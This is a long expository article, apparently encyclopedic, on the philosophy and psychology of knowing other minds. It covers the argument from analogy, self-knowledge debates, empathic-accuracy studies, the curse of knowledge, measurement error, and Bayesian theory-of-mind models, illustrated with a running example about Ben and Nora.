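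The second objection is that Mill generalizes from a single case, like someone who concludes that every house has a piano because his own does. Ayer replied that a person observes countless links between mental states and behaviour in his own life. The earlier encyclopedia entry rejects this reply, because all those links involve one body and are compatible with other bodies having no mental states. Hyslop accepts that there is only one case but thinks one can be enough to establish a causal connection. He recommends starting from the brain rather than behaviour, because like causes have like effects. A brain state that causes pain in him should therefore cause pain in others, whereas similar behaviour might have different causes.

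The third objection, which Norman Malcolm took from Wittgenstein, is that nobody could learn what pain *is* from their own case. To think about Nora's headache, Ben would have to imagine a pain he doesn't feel on the model of pains he does feel, which Wittgenstein thought "none too easy". Imagining a pain moving from his hand to his arm doesn't help, because it is still his own pain. It is unclear how someone whose concept of pain came only from looking inward could apply it to anyone else.

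These objections matter less for thin doubt. Once Ben assumes that Nora has mental states, he can infer that she is annoyed from the fact that he would be, then check by asking her or watching what she does next. Neither check is perfect, since she may be wrong about herself, but he can at least test his conclusion. He can also draw on the many other people he has met, not just on himself. His main remaining problem is whether Nora resembles him in the relevant respect.

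Robert Pargetter proposed in 1984 that people can justify believing in other minds without relying on their own case. Scientists believe in electrons because electrons best explain what they observe, and on his view people can believe in other minds for the same reason. He considers three rival explanations and finds them all implausible: that God works other people like puppets, that only his own behaviour is caused by mental states, and that other people's mental states are entirely unlike his. Inference to the best explanation can also support belief in the minds of people or animals who behave very differently from oneself, which is difficult for an argument from analogy. David Chalmers thinks this is about as good a solution to the problem as we are going to get.

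Andrew Melnyk replied in 1994 that the inference still relies on one's own case. Behaviour alone might lead an observer to suppose that something inside people makes them pull their hands away from fires, but not that it hurts. To know what hurting is like, the observer has to have been hurt. Melnyk suggested that a complete answer would need more than one approach. His reply is strongest for sensations. Ben could probably watch when Nora runs for the bus and work out that she believes it leaves at nine, without consulting his own experience of having beliefs.

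In *Testimony and Other Minds*, Gomes argues that testimony can be a basic way of knowing what others think, one that doesn't depend on already having another way. He defends this against the natural objection that Ben can't learn anything from the words "I want the job" unless he already takes them to express a thought. But testimony also passes on any mistakes that speakers make about themselves. Nora was sincere when she said she wanted the job, but she was mistaken, and Ben would have been too if he had simply believed her.

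### Inheriting one's own mistakes

If Ben judges Nora by analogy with himself, his mistakes about himself can become mistakes about her. Suppose he put off ten decisions last year and thinks that in nine of them he didn't want to go ahead. In fact this was true of only five, and in the other five he wanted to go ahead but was afraid of the paperwork. He now sees that Nora hasn't signed her job contract, and by analogy he is 90 per cent confident that she doesn't want the job. Yet even if she is exactly like him, her delay justifies only 50 per cent confidence.

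Ben would not correct this error by watching Nora put off more decisions, because he would interpret each delay by the same faulty rule. He could correct it by learning how other people's delays turned out. Inference to the best explanation carries over his mistakes about himself only where it relies on his own case, as Melnyk thinks it must for sensations. Perception, as Dretske describes it, need not rely on the perceiver's own case at all. Tom's wife, for example, may be able to tell when he is angry because she has seen him angry many times, whether or not she understands her own temper.

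Psychologists and some philosophers ask how people actually form beliefs about other minds, which is a separate question from what could justify those beliefs. On the *theory* account, people apply a body of knowledge about how minds work to what they see and remember. David Premack and Guy Woodruff's 1978 study of problem-solving in chimpanzees helped start this line of research. On the *simulation* account of Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Goldman, people use their own minds as a model. To predict what Nora will decide, Ben pretends to be in her situation and sees what he decides.

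Simulation also starts from oneself, but it can sometimes avoid the mistake about the ten decisions. Ben may firmly believe that flattery doesn't affect him. But if he imagines the new hospital's director praising his work, he may find himself warming to the job, and so correctly predict that Nora will. He has used his actual susceptibility to flattery rather than his false belief about it. He still has to recognize what he feels in the imagined situation, which Goldman thinks people do by introspection. Gordon wants to avoid relying on introspection or on an inference from oneself to the other person. In his version, Ben imagines *being* Nora rather than asking what he would do in her place. Either way, the method fails if she differs from Ben in some respect that he leaves out.

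Many researchers now combine the two accounts. Others think both put too much weight on observing people from a distance. Shaun Gallagher and Dan Zahavi argue that much of our understanding of others comes from interacting with them in shared situations. Gallagher and Anika Fiebich later defended a pluralist position, that people use inference, simulation, perception or interaction depending on the case. This makes it unlikely that a single error rate applies to all knowledge of other minds.

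### One faculty or two

Gopnik extends the theory account to self-knowledge. Winokur (2022) distinguishes two features that self-knowledge seems to have: it is *privileged*, meaning more secure than knowledge of others, and *peculiar*, meaning that people get it by a method suited only to their own minds. Those who hold the *parity view* deny that it has either feature, and Winokur counts Gopnik, Peter Carruthers and Cassam among them. Self-knowledge could also have one feature without the other, since a method suited only to one's own mind might be unreliable, and a method that people also use on others might work better on themselves because they have more information.

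Gilbert Ryle (*The Concept of Mind*, 1949) is the usual example of an early parity theorist. His critics read him as claiming that people infer their own thoughts from their own behaviour. In *Reading One's Own Mind*, Nichols and Stich call this kind of theory "the crazy version" because they find it so implausible. The objection is that people can sit almost motionless and still report in detail what they are thinking.

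Researchers can check some of these reports. In one kind of experiment, people multiply 36 by 24 while thinking aloud, and researchers can compare the steps they report with the steps the problem requires. In another, people say whether two letters, such as R and P, are in alphabetical order, and then explain how they decided. They report running through a string of letters, and the time they took matches the number of letters in the string. Nichols and Stich conclude that neither behaviour nor memory could supply enough evidence for such accurate reports.

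A parity theorist can answer that people have evidence about themselves that others lack. Gopnik suggested that people might detect a vague inner activity, which she called "the Cartesian buzz". Nichols and Stich object that nobody could work out from a buzz that she wants to spend next Christmas in Paris. The theorist could instead say that people have information about their own beliefs and desires as such. But then they need no theory to interpret it, and Nichols and Stich see this as a reason to posit a separate *monitoring mechanism*, which detects a person's own mental states without using the knowledge she relies on to understand others. They don't assign this mechanism the task of *reasoning*, the ability to predict what someone will do from what she thinks and wants.

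Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, holds that a single "mindreading" faculty produces all knowledge of beliefs, desires and decisions, one's own and other people's, and that it works only from sensory information. The extra evidence people have about themselves includes inner speech and mental images. Someone who multiplies 36 by 24 in her head can hear herself saying the numbers, so Carruthers would expect her to report the calculation accurately. Such reports are therefore consistent with his theory, though they count against the theory that people rely on their outward behaviour.

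Carruthers still has to explain how people interpret their inner speech. A commentator on his essay imagines hearing himself say inwardly that university fees should not rise. To conclude that he believes this, he seems to need some reason to think that his inner speech usually matches his beliefs, and it is hard to see how he could have confirmed that without some other way of knowing what he believed. But the commentator suspects that Carruthers may not mean "interpretation" to be this kind of inference. If it is an automatic process, people may not need to have confirmed that their inner speech matches their beliefs.

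Carruthers also explains why self-knowledge *feels* direct. He thinks the mindreading faculty uses two shortcuts: if a person thinks she is in a mental state, then she is in it, and if she thinks she isn't, then she isn't. These save effort in interpreting what other people say about themselves. When a person applies them to herself, they leave no room for a mistake, so her judgments about her own mind would seem obviously infallible to her whether or not they were. Nothing prompts her to look for a second meaning in her own words, either, though she might look for one in a friend's words if she suspected the friend of hiding something.

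### What the evidence favours

If people use the same faculty to understand their own minds and other people's, children should learn to do both at about the same age, damage to the faculty should impair both, and people should make similar mistakes about themselves and others. If self-knowledge has its own mechanism, damage could impair either kind of knowledge alone.

Gopnik's evidence from children seems to favour the view that the same limits apply to knowing our own minds and other people's. In *How we know our minds* (1993), she places the change in children's understanding of their own past mental states and other people's at about age 4. In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner had found that children between 4 and 6 could attribute a false belief to someone else, while 3-year-olds could not.

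But a child who misreports what she used to think is describing a belief she no longer has. A mechanism that detected only present beliefs would not help her, and she would have to reconstruct the old belief much as she would somebody else's. Her mistake is therefore compatible with a separate mechanism for present beliefs. Researchers also dispute whether children acquire the concept of false belief at age 4. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported signs that 15-month-old infants already have it, and other researchers have argued that 3-year-olds fail the original test for reasons other than lacking the concept. If the test is too demanding for them, they might fail two versions of it at the same age without using the same faculty for both.

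Both sides also appeal to autism. Uta Frith and Francesca Happé suggested that if autism impairs the mechanism for understanding mental states, autistic people may know as little about their own minds as about other people's. Nichols and Stich argue that the two abilities may be damaged independently in some cases of autism and schizophrenia. Carruthers cites evidence from the same two conditions to support his view that a single faculty underlies both abilities.

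If people with some condition judge others badly but themselves well, that isn't enough to show that the two abilities depend on separate faculties, because the test of self-judgment may just have been easier. Researchers therefore look for a *double dissociation*, in which a second group shows the opposite pattern, since the difficulty of the tests can't explain both results. They also need a way to tell whether people are right about themselves, and for many mental states there isn't a good one. A single faculty might also have two modes of access, one for oneself and one for others. This hypothesis predicts some shared impairments and some separate ones, so finding either kind would be weak evidence against it.

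Carruthers gives the most weight to people's mistakes about their own attitudes. His main example resembles Bem and McConnell's experiment. Students who strongly oppose higher tuition fees write essays in favour of them. Only those who think they chose freely to do so report a changed opinion, although their arguments are no better than the others'. Believing they chose freely seems to make them feel bad, and they seem to relieve that feeling with the first answer that lets them. If the experimenter first asks how important the issue is, they say it hardly matters and then report their original opposition unchanged.

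Carruthers argues that these students haven't changed their minds before they answer. They imagine various answers and choose the one that makes them feel better, because it makes what they did seem less bad. They apparently don't know what they really think, because if they did, they would know that they were lying, which should make them feel worse.

The weak point in Carruthers's argument is his claim that no plausible mechanism would make the students form a new belief when they see the question. A student using Evans's method to answer whether she opposes higher fees would consider whether higher fees are bad. If her discomfort biased her thinking about fees, she could reach a new conclusion on the spot and report it correctly. This would explain why only the students who chose freely change their answers, and why they change them only when asked. Carruthers could reply that it would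 be odd for one questionnaire item to overturn a firmly held belief. Still, the experiment as he describes it doesn't rule out a biased change of mind.

Goldman and, in their later work, Nichols and Stich accept that people sometimes interpret themselves as they interpret others, but hold that at other times people have privileged knowledge of their own thoughts. Carruthers reasonably objects that they need a principled account of *when* each happens, since people make mistakes about ordinary thoughts that they should have been attending to. But as his commentator notes, mistakes about oneself show only that self-knowledge is fallible. Showing that it is no better than knowledge of others requires comparing the two.

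### Who judges a person's character better

In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Simine Vazire explains that it is hard to judge how much self-knowledge people have without a point of comparison. She therefore compares the accuracy of people's views of their own personalities with the accuracy of their friends' and relatives' views of them. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl documented how strongly people believe that each person knows herself best, then tested self-ratings and other people's ratings against daily behaviour.

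Vazire (2010) proposed in *Who Knows What About a Person* that whether people or those around them judge their personality more accurately depends on the trait. People should be better judges of their own traits that are hard to observe from outside, such as neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxious and upset. Others should be better judges of highly evaluative traits, meaning those that are clearly good or bad to have. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, she reported that people's ratings of themselves on traits such as intelligence and attractiveness had almost no relationship to reality, with some people rating themselves too high and others too low. People close to them often gave even more flattering ratings, but still rated the more intelligent people higher than the less intelligent ones.

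According to Vazire and Carlson, some of these blind spots probably come from a lack of information and others from motives that distort how people see themselves. A friend's advantage on evaluative traits also depends on how close the friend is. In replies published by the National Humanities Center (2010), Vazire wrote that traits that are both internal and evaluative, such as insecurity, are hard even for friends to detect, and that people who are very close are probably the best judges. Taking all traits together, she concluded in a project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, that people know themselves about as well as others know them, but no better.

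Other work found a similar division. W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge* describes a 1996 study by Kolar and colleagues in which close acquaintances predicted a person's behaviour, including how assertive and talkative she was, better than the person did in nearly every comparison. The same textbook reports that people have better insight than anyone else into their own emotional experience. Part of this contrast comes from how behaviour and emotion are measured. Acquaintances have been observing the person's behaviour for years, whereas a measure of emotion based on her own daily reports would favour her.

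These findings are a counterexample to the third premise of the asymmetry argument, because acquaintances with only indirect evidence did better on some questions than the people they were judging. The findings don't decide between the parity view and a separate mechanism, since both predict that people know their own anxiety better than others do. Carruthers would attribute this to inner speech, which is part of people's evidence about themselves, and Nichols and Stich would attribute it to people's ability to monitor their own anxiety. Neither theory is needed to explain why vanity or low self-esteem makes people poor judges of their own intelligence.

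Personality traits are also much more stable than most of what people try to read in one another. A friend can judge someone's talkativeness from hundreds of conversations over several years, but Ben's evidence was two weeks and one unsigned contract. Nora may well be the better judge of how anxious she is, and Ben of how assertive she is, but personality ratings don't show which of them could better tell whether she wanted the job.

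## How accurately people judge what others think and know

To find out how well Ben can read Nora's passing thoughts, a researcher needs a record of what she was thinking at the time. In the early 1990s the psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed a way of getting one. They film a person, whom they call the target, during a conversation or an interview. The target then watches the recording, pauses it wherever she remembers having had a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. Other people, the perceivers, watch the recording up to each of those moments and write down what they believe was going through her mind. Independent judges compare the two descriptions and award 2 points if they are essentially the same, 1 if they are similar and 0 if they are different. A perceiver's *empathic accuracy* is the percentage of the available points that he earns. (*Inferential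 accuracy in classroom contexts* prefers a different name, since a poker player could use the same skill to take an opponent's money.)

Scores are usually low. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, men earned an average of about 20 per cent of the available points for inferring their partners' thoughts. A close guess earned half as many points as a correct one, so a man whose partner recorded ten thoughts could score 20 per cent by getting two right or by coming close on four, and missing the rest. Hodges and Kezer (2021) write in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* that people are not very accurate at inferring strangers' thoughts but do better than chance. Friends can also draw on what they already know about the target, such as religious beliefs.

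Hodges and Kezer also describe experiments on which clues people need to judge what others are thinking. People who only heard a recording were about as accurate as people who both saw and heard it, and both groups were more accurate than people who saw the video with the sound filtered so that they couldn't make out the words. In a 2007 study, even people who only read a transcript were more accurate than people who watched without sound. So Ben would probably learn more from listening to Nora on the telephone than from watching her face through a window.

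Hodges and Kezer had 326 White American students infer the thoughts of nine men from the Middle East. They expected the students' stereotypes to be hostile and false, so they predicted that students who relied on them would be less accurate. Instead, the students whose guesses were more stereotypical were more accurate. Hodges and Kezer suggest that the stereotypes may have been less negative than they had expected. An earlier study of new mothers had found the same pattern, because the mothers really were thinking about lost sleep and how much they loved their babies. Evidently, a generalization about a group can improve accuracy scores without any insight into the individual.

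### Being easier to read from the inside

Nora may also misjudge how well Ben reads her. The *illusion of transparency* is the tendency to overestimate how well others can tell what one is thinking or feeling. Thomas Gilovich, Kenneth Savitsky and Victoria Medvec demonstrated it in *The illusion of transparency* (1998), using people who lied and people who tried to hide their disgust at what they were tasting. According to You Are Not So Smart's *The Illusion of Transparency* (2010), about half of the liars thought others had caught them, but only about a quarter were caught.

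Van Boven, Medvec and Gilovich (2003), in *The Illusion of Transparency in Negotiations*, found the illusion both in negotiators who were concealing their preferences and in experienced negotiators who were trying to communicate some of theirs. The second result is probably more important for everyday misunderstandings, because someone who thinks she has already made herself clear has little reason to say more.

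The most famous example is Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral research at Stanford University. As *Tappers and Listeners* describes it, she asked people to choose a well-known song, such as "Happy Birthday", and tap its rhythm on a table for a listener to identify. The tappers predicted that listeners would name the song half the time. The Decision Lab's *Curse of Knowledge* reports that listeners recognized 3 of 120 melodies, or 2.5 per cent. The tappers couldn't help hearing the tune in their heads as they tapped, but the listeners heard only the taps.

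### The curse of knowledge

The tappers' mistake is an example of the *curse of knowledge*, the tendency of people who know an answer to overestimate how much others know. In 2007 Susan Birch and Paul Bloom reported, in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, that it affects adults even in a task much like the false-belief tests psychologists give young children.

Participants read about a girl called Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. While she is out, her sister Denise moves the violin to another container and rearranges the containers, so that a red one is now where the blue one was. Participants then estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each of the four containers. Vicki doesn't know that the violin has been moved, so she should look in the blue one. Participants who knew only that Denise had moved the violin to "another container"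 gave the red one an average probability of 23 per cent. Those who knew that the violin was in the red container gave it 34 per cent, which suggests that their own knowledge affected their predictions of what Vicki would do.

*Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, 2014) repeated the experiment in seven versions and found a smaller effect. The seven versions had about 3,000 participants in all, compared with 150 in the original. The paper calculated the effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. It was 0.47 for the original study and 0.20 for the seven experiments combined. In the largest of the seven, the two groups' averages were 22 and 17 per cent.

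Even this small difference may not be entirely a curse of knowledge. In one of the seven experiments, people who knew that the violin was in the *purple* container also rated the red one higher than uninformed people did, although they had no reason to think the violin was there. In another experiment, they rated it lower. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt suggest that keeping two conflicting versions of events in mind may itself interfere with people's answers. And most of the error in the original study didn't depend on knowing where the violin was. People who didn't know gave the three wrong containers a combined 29 per cent, compared with 41 per cent among those who knew it was in the red one.

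(The curse may matter more for children. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* reports that young children are as likely as older ones to pass a false-belief test that doesn't require them to set aside what they know.)

The evidence for a curse of knowledge is more convincing when people estimate what others have learned. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, gave 131 students the same 40 trivia questions three times. After answering each question, the students saw the correct answer and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without having studied it. A separate group of 100 students had already answered the questions without help and got an average of 44 per cent right. The estimates were 9 percentage points too high in the first round and 12 too high in the third, by which time the students' own scores had risen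 from 43 to 88 per cent. In a second experiment, estimates did not rise for questions whose answers the students never saw.

Learning the answers also made the students slightly worse at telling hard questions from easy ones. The correlation between their estimates and the questions' actual difficulty fell from 0.55 to 0.49. A teacher with this problem would overrate her class and be slightly worse at judging which topics need more time.

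### Starting from oneself

Gilovich and his colleagues explain the illusion of transparency by *anchoring and adjustment*. To judge how she appears to Ben, Nora starts from how she feels, because that is most vivid to her. She knows he can't feel it, so she adjusts her estimate, but not by enough. Many psychologists explain the curse of knowledge the same way, with the judge's own knowledge as the starting point.

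This habit is more harmful when two people differ widely, as a simple model with invented numbers shows. Suppose that people always adjust halfway from their own position to the other person's. Nora rates her nervousness at 80 on a scale of 100, and Ben would rate it at 30. She guesses that he would say 55, which is 25 points too high. If she had rated it at 40, she would have guessed 35 and been only 5 points too high. Her error is always half the gap between them, so when they are alike, she can be quite accurate without understanding him.

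People sometimes predict others' views less accurately by adjusting for differences than they would by assuming others agree with them. In a 1987 study by Stephen Hoch, married people predicted each other's preferences, and they would have been more accurate if they had given their own. Suppose a couple agree on 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions. If the husband predicts his wife's answers by giving his own, he will get 80 right. If he tries to adjust for how she differs from him, he might get only 70 right. But if he gives his own answers for a stranger who agrees with him on only 50 questions, he will do no better than chance.

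Tullis and Feder doubt that too little adjustment explains everything they found. Before the students had learned the answers, whether they knew one was a good clue to whether their peers would. By the third round they knew nearly all of them, so the clue was much less useful, but the students' reliance on it fell by even more than its usefulness did. When Tullis and Feder reduced that reliance further in an experiment, the students got no better at telling hard questions from easy ones. Tullis and Feder conclude that the students readily relied less on their own experience but had nothing better to replace it with. This explanation covers the students' confusion about which questions were hard, but Tullis and Feder say their data can't settle why the students' estimates were too high overall.

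### Imagining and asking

People who rely too much on their own point of view are usually told to imagine themselves in the other person's place. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley asked 336 people whether this would help with various tests of understanding others, and 68 per cent said that it would. They then tested this in 25 experiments. In the first 15, people judged strangers' emotions from faces, eyes or posture, told real smiles from fake ones, or tried to spot lies. In most of the others, they predicted the tastes and opinions of strangers or romantic partners. Some participants were told to imagine being the other person, while a control group received no instructions or could use any strategy they liked.

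Across all the experiments, people who imagined being someone else were slightly less accurate than the control group (*d* = −0.23). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who did this scored higher than only about 41 per cent of the control group. The instructions reduced people's reliance on their own point of view, most clearly in the task about Vicki's violin, but whatever they relied on instead was no more accurate.

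This doesn't show that thinking about other people's points of view is useless. As Eyal and colleagues point out, the control group had to do that too, because the task was to say what someone else thought or felt. A politician who would otherwise draft a policy without considering how voters see it might well benefit from a reminder to do so.

The last experiment added the strategy of asking the other person. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements, such as "I have somewhat old-fashioned tastes and habits", on a seven-point scale. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements. The partners answered in words, so the predictors still had to turn the answers into numbers.

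| What the predictor did | Predictions exactly right, out of 20 | Number the predictor thought were exactly right | Correlation with the partner's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.9 | 12.6 | 0.50 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 | 0.39 |
| Asked about all 20 statements | 8.6 | 14.8 | 0.81 |

Random guessing would get about three exactly right. Predictors who could ask about only half the statements improved on that half but did no better than the control group on the rest.

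Every group greatly overestimated its own accuracy. The people who asked were far more accurate than the others, but average confidence was about 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 in all the groups. Someone's confidence that she understands her partner is therefore a poor guide to whether she has asked him. The review *Through a looking glass darkly* likewise concludes that asking is the most widely effective method and that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using a method that works.

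### When the answer key may be wrong

It isn't surprising that asking worked best, because the predictors heard what their partners said about themselves, and Eyal and colleagues then scored them against what the same partners wrote about themselves. If a man told his wife that he had old-fashioned tastes and then agreed with the statement on paper, her prediction that he would agree counted as correct whether or not his tastes were old-fashioned. The conversation may also have changed some opinions, since couples who had discussed all the statements reported more similar views than couples in the control group.

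Eyal and colleagues acknowledge that people may lie or not know their own minds. They reply that self-reports of conscious beliefs and attitudes are still the best predictors of behaviour, and that conscious experience is usually what people want to know about. This defence is reasonable for statements about tastes but weaker for motives and for desires like Nora's, where sincere reports can be wrong.

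Ickes's method has the same difficulty. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds and Prosocial Outcomes* argues that researchers can check a judgement of someone's personality against what acquaintances say, but that more or less by necessity only the target can supply the criterion for judging her passing thoughts and feelings. When she watches the recording, she may misremember what she was thinking or leave out something embarrassing. A perceiver who correctly guessed the embarrassing thought would then score 0 for that guess.

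If the mistakes in a criterion are random, there is a standard way of estimating how much they matter, which Charles Spearman published in 1904. It uses the *reliability* of a measure, which is how strongly two equally good measurements of the same thing would correlate. A reliability of 1 means that there is no random error. The *attenuation formula* is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the guesses × reliability of the reports)

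Suppose Ben's underlying judgements of how much his colleagues want to leave their jobs correlate at 0.80 with how much they really do. His guesses have a reliability of 0.90, but the colleagues' reports vary with their mood on the day and have a reliability of only 0.60. The square root of the product of these reliabilities is about 0.735. Multiplying the true correlation by this figure gives an observed correlation of about 0.59, which makes Ben look like a much poorer judge than he is. Even if the true correlation were 1, a researcher would observe only about 0.73.

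A researcher who knows both reliabilities can divide 0.59 by 0.735 to recover the 0.80. But if the colleagues' reports really had a reliability of 0.90, the right answer would be about 0.65, so underestimating reliability can make a mediocre judge look good. Reliability is hard to estimate for passing thoughts, since nobody can have the same thought again in the same circumstances and report it afresh. Agreement among the scoring judges is easy to measure, but it shows only whether they compare two descriptions consistently, not whether the target's description was right.

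Random error in the partners' ratings also can't be the main reason the control group in the last experiment reached a correlation of only 0.50. Predictors who had asked their partners reached 0.81 with the same kind of ratings, so the ratings were steady enough to predict well.

The formula doesn't correct for systematic mistakes. If Nora had said every Monday for ten weeks that she wanted the new job, her reports would have been perfectly consistent and wrong each time. The formula is also valid only if the judge's errors are unrelated to the target's, and they are related when the judge simply believes what the target says.

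Suppose that Nora answers 100 yes-or-no questions about what she wants, and 80 of her answers are true. Ben asks her all 100 questions and repeats her answers. If a study uses Nora's answers as its criterion, Ben will score 100 per cent, though he is right about only 80 questions. Nora's sister doesn't ask, but she is right about 90, and her mistakes are independent of Nora's. She will match Nora's answers on 74 questions, 72 where both are right and 2 where both are wrong. The study will therefore rank her far below Ben, although she knows better what Nora wants.

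### Criteria that don't depend on self-report

Some tests avoid the problem by using expressions that people produced deliberately. In the smile test that Eyal and colleagues used, for example, the people in the videos had trained to smile with or without the muscles involved in a genuine smile. The correct answer is therefore known, but it describes a face, and the people in the videos may have felt nothing. People who do well on such tests also tend to be only slightly better at inferring thoughts. *Emotion recognition accuracy only weakly predicts empathic accuracy in a standard paradigm* (Flykt, Dewari and colleagues, 2023) reports a weak relationship between 101 people's scores on the two kinds of task.

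Researchers can also test what people know, as Tullis and Feder did, but a test can miss some of that knowledge. Tullis and Feder counted only correctly spelled answers, so a student who knew the answer but misspelled it counted as not knowing it. This rule could account for some of the 9-point overestimate in the first round, but it can't explain why the overestimate grew. They also compared estimates with the percentage of a group who knew each answer, so the experiment doesn't show how well anyone could judge a particular student. There is no comparable test for what someone hopes or fears.

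The clearest test of accuracy uses beliefs that the experimenter fixes in advance. Vicki's belief that her violin is in the blue container is part of the story, but Vicki is fictional and her belief is very simple. An experimenter can also control what real people see, but then has to assume that they paid attention and drew the obvious conclusion. Newton's tapping study had a known correct answer too, since each tapper had chosen a particular song, but it measured only whether listeners could identify the song, not whether they could tell anything else about the tapper's mind.

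Later behaviour can reveal attitudes people don't report, including ones they don't know they have. But an action such as leaving a contract unsigned can have several causes, and a person may have changed her mind by the time she acts.

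## How errors combine when one mind models another

When Ben relies on what Nora tells him to judge what she wants, he can go wrong because she is mistaken about herself or because he misunderstands her. If he passes his conclusion on to a colleague, the colleague can misunderstand him as well.

### A chain of reports

The simplest case is a yes-or-no question, such as whether Nora wants the job. The first link in the chain is her own judgement, the second is Ben's understanding of what she says, and the third is the colleague's understanding of Ben. Suppose each link is right with the same probability *a*, and that errors are independent, so a mistake at one link doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. Assume errors are also symmetric, so each link is as likely to turn a yes into a no as a no into a yes.

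After two links, the answer is right if both links worked or if both failed, because a second mistake reverses the first. With *a* = 0.9, the chance that both worked is 0.81 and the chance that both failed is 0.01, so accuracy is 0.82. In general, if accuracy so far is *c*, the next link brings it to *ac* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*). A little algebra shows that each link multiplies the answer's lead over a coin toss, *c* − ½, by 2*a* − 1. The chain starts from the truth, with an accuracy of 1 and a lead of ½, so after *n* links:

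accuracy = ½ × (1 + (2*a* − 1)ⁿ)

With *a* = 0.9, each link keeps 80 per cent of the remaining lead over chance. Accuracy after one, two, three and four links is therefore 0.90, 0.82, 0.76 and 0.70, and it approaches 0.5 as the chain grows.

If the links differ in accuracy, each has its own factor. Suppose Nora is right about her desires 80 per cent of the time and Ben understands her correctly 95 per cent of the time. Their factors are 0.6 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.54, so Ben is right about her desires 77 per cent of the time. Even if he understood her perfectly, he would be right only 80 per cent of the time.

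With more than two possible answers, a second mistake rarely restores the right one. If the question were which of 20 careers Nora wanted, four links, each 0.9 accurate, would leave accuracy close to 0.9⁴, or 0.66. Asymmetric errors can leave average accuracy unchanged and still do more damage. Four gossips in a row might never mishear a yes but hear one no in five as a yes. If yes and no are equally common at the start, accuracy at the end is again 0.70, but every mistake turns a no into a yes, and 59 per cent of the noes end up as yeses.

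### Agreeing without being right

Ben might check his conclusion by asking whether Nora's sister agrees. Suppose he and the sister are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. They are both right 64 per cent of the time and both wrong 4 per cent, so they agree on 68 per cent of questions. When they agree, they are right 94 per cent of the time.

Now suppose both asked Nora, who is right 80 per cent of the time, and each understood her correctly 95 per cent of the time. They agree on about 90 per cent of questions, but are right on only 80 per cent of those, barely more often than either of them alone. Their agreement makes it unlikely that one of them misheard, but it is no evidence about whether Nora was mistaken. Someone who judged them by how often they agree would trust them more in this second case, even though their agreement is weaker evidence that they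 are right.

People can also share a mistake by sharing a theory, as Nisbett and Wilson's subjects and outsiders apparently did. If Nora explains herself using a theory that Ben also believes, her explanation will convince him whether or not it is true. (Shared errors also undermine the attenuation formula.)

### What a missing umbrella reveals

Ben could try to avoid inheriting Nora's mistakes by ignoring what she says and watching what she does. But to infer a belief from an action, he has to assume something about what she wants.

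Suppose that he sees her leave for work without an umbrella. She takes one only if she expects rain *and* minds getting wet, and when both are true she always takes it. Before he looked, Ben thought there was an even chance that she expected rain. *Bayes' rule* is the standard way to update such a probability on new evidence:

P(expects rain, given no umbrella) = P(no umbrella, given that she expects rain) × P(expects rain) ÷ P(no umbrella)

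Over 100 mornings, Nora expects rain on 50. If there is a 0.8 chance that she minds getting wet, whatever the forecast, she takes an umbrella on 40 of those 50 mornings and leaves it behind on 10. She also leaves it behind on the 50 mornings when she doesn't expect rain. So she goes out without an umbrella on 60 mornings and expects rain on 10 of them. The probability that she expects rain, given that she has no umbrella, is therefore 10/60, or about 0.17.

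If the chance that Nora minds is only 0.4, she leaves the umbrella behind on 30 of the 50 mornings when she expects rain. The probability that she expects rain, given that she left it behind, is then 30/80, or 0.375. Ben has seen the same thing in both cases, but the belief he should attribute to her depends on the desire he assumed she had.

He can also treat the desire as something to find out. With a 0.8 chance that she minds, the four possible combinations change like this:

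| Nora's state of mind | Before Ben looks | After he sees no umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Expects rain, minds getting wet | 0.4 | 0 |
| Expects rain, doesn't mind | 0.1 | 1/6 |
| Doesn't expect rain, minds | 0.4 | 4/6 |
| Doesn't expect rain, doesn't mind | 0.1 | 1/6 |

The chance that she minds has fallen from 0.8 to 0.67, and it now depends on whether she expected rain. If Ben learns that she hates getting wet, he can be sure that she didn't expect rain. If he learns that she doesn't mind, the missing umbrella is no longer evidence about what she expected, and the chance that she expected rain returns to 0.5. If she takes an umbrella the next day, she must mind getting wet. Since that dislike usually changes more slowly than the forecast, he can conclude that she didn't expect rain the day before.

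### Inferring belief and desire together

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) argues that people make this kind of joint inference when they watch someone move around. In its main example, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks come to his campus, but there are only two parking spots. He sees the Korean truck in the near spot, walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch an animation of this judge that he wanted Mexican food most and had wrongly believed that the Mexican truck was behind the building.

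Baker and colleagues' computer model, *Bayesian theory of mind*, reaches the same judgement by working backwards from a theory of how people act. In this theory, the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs rationally, and takes an efficient route to what he wants, with each step counting slightly against a route. He occasionally makes a worse move, as real people do. For each combination of beliefs and desires, the model calculates how likely the student would be to take the path he took, and multiplies this by how likely the combination was to begin with.

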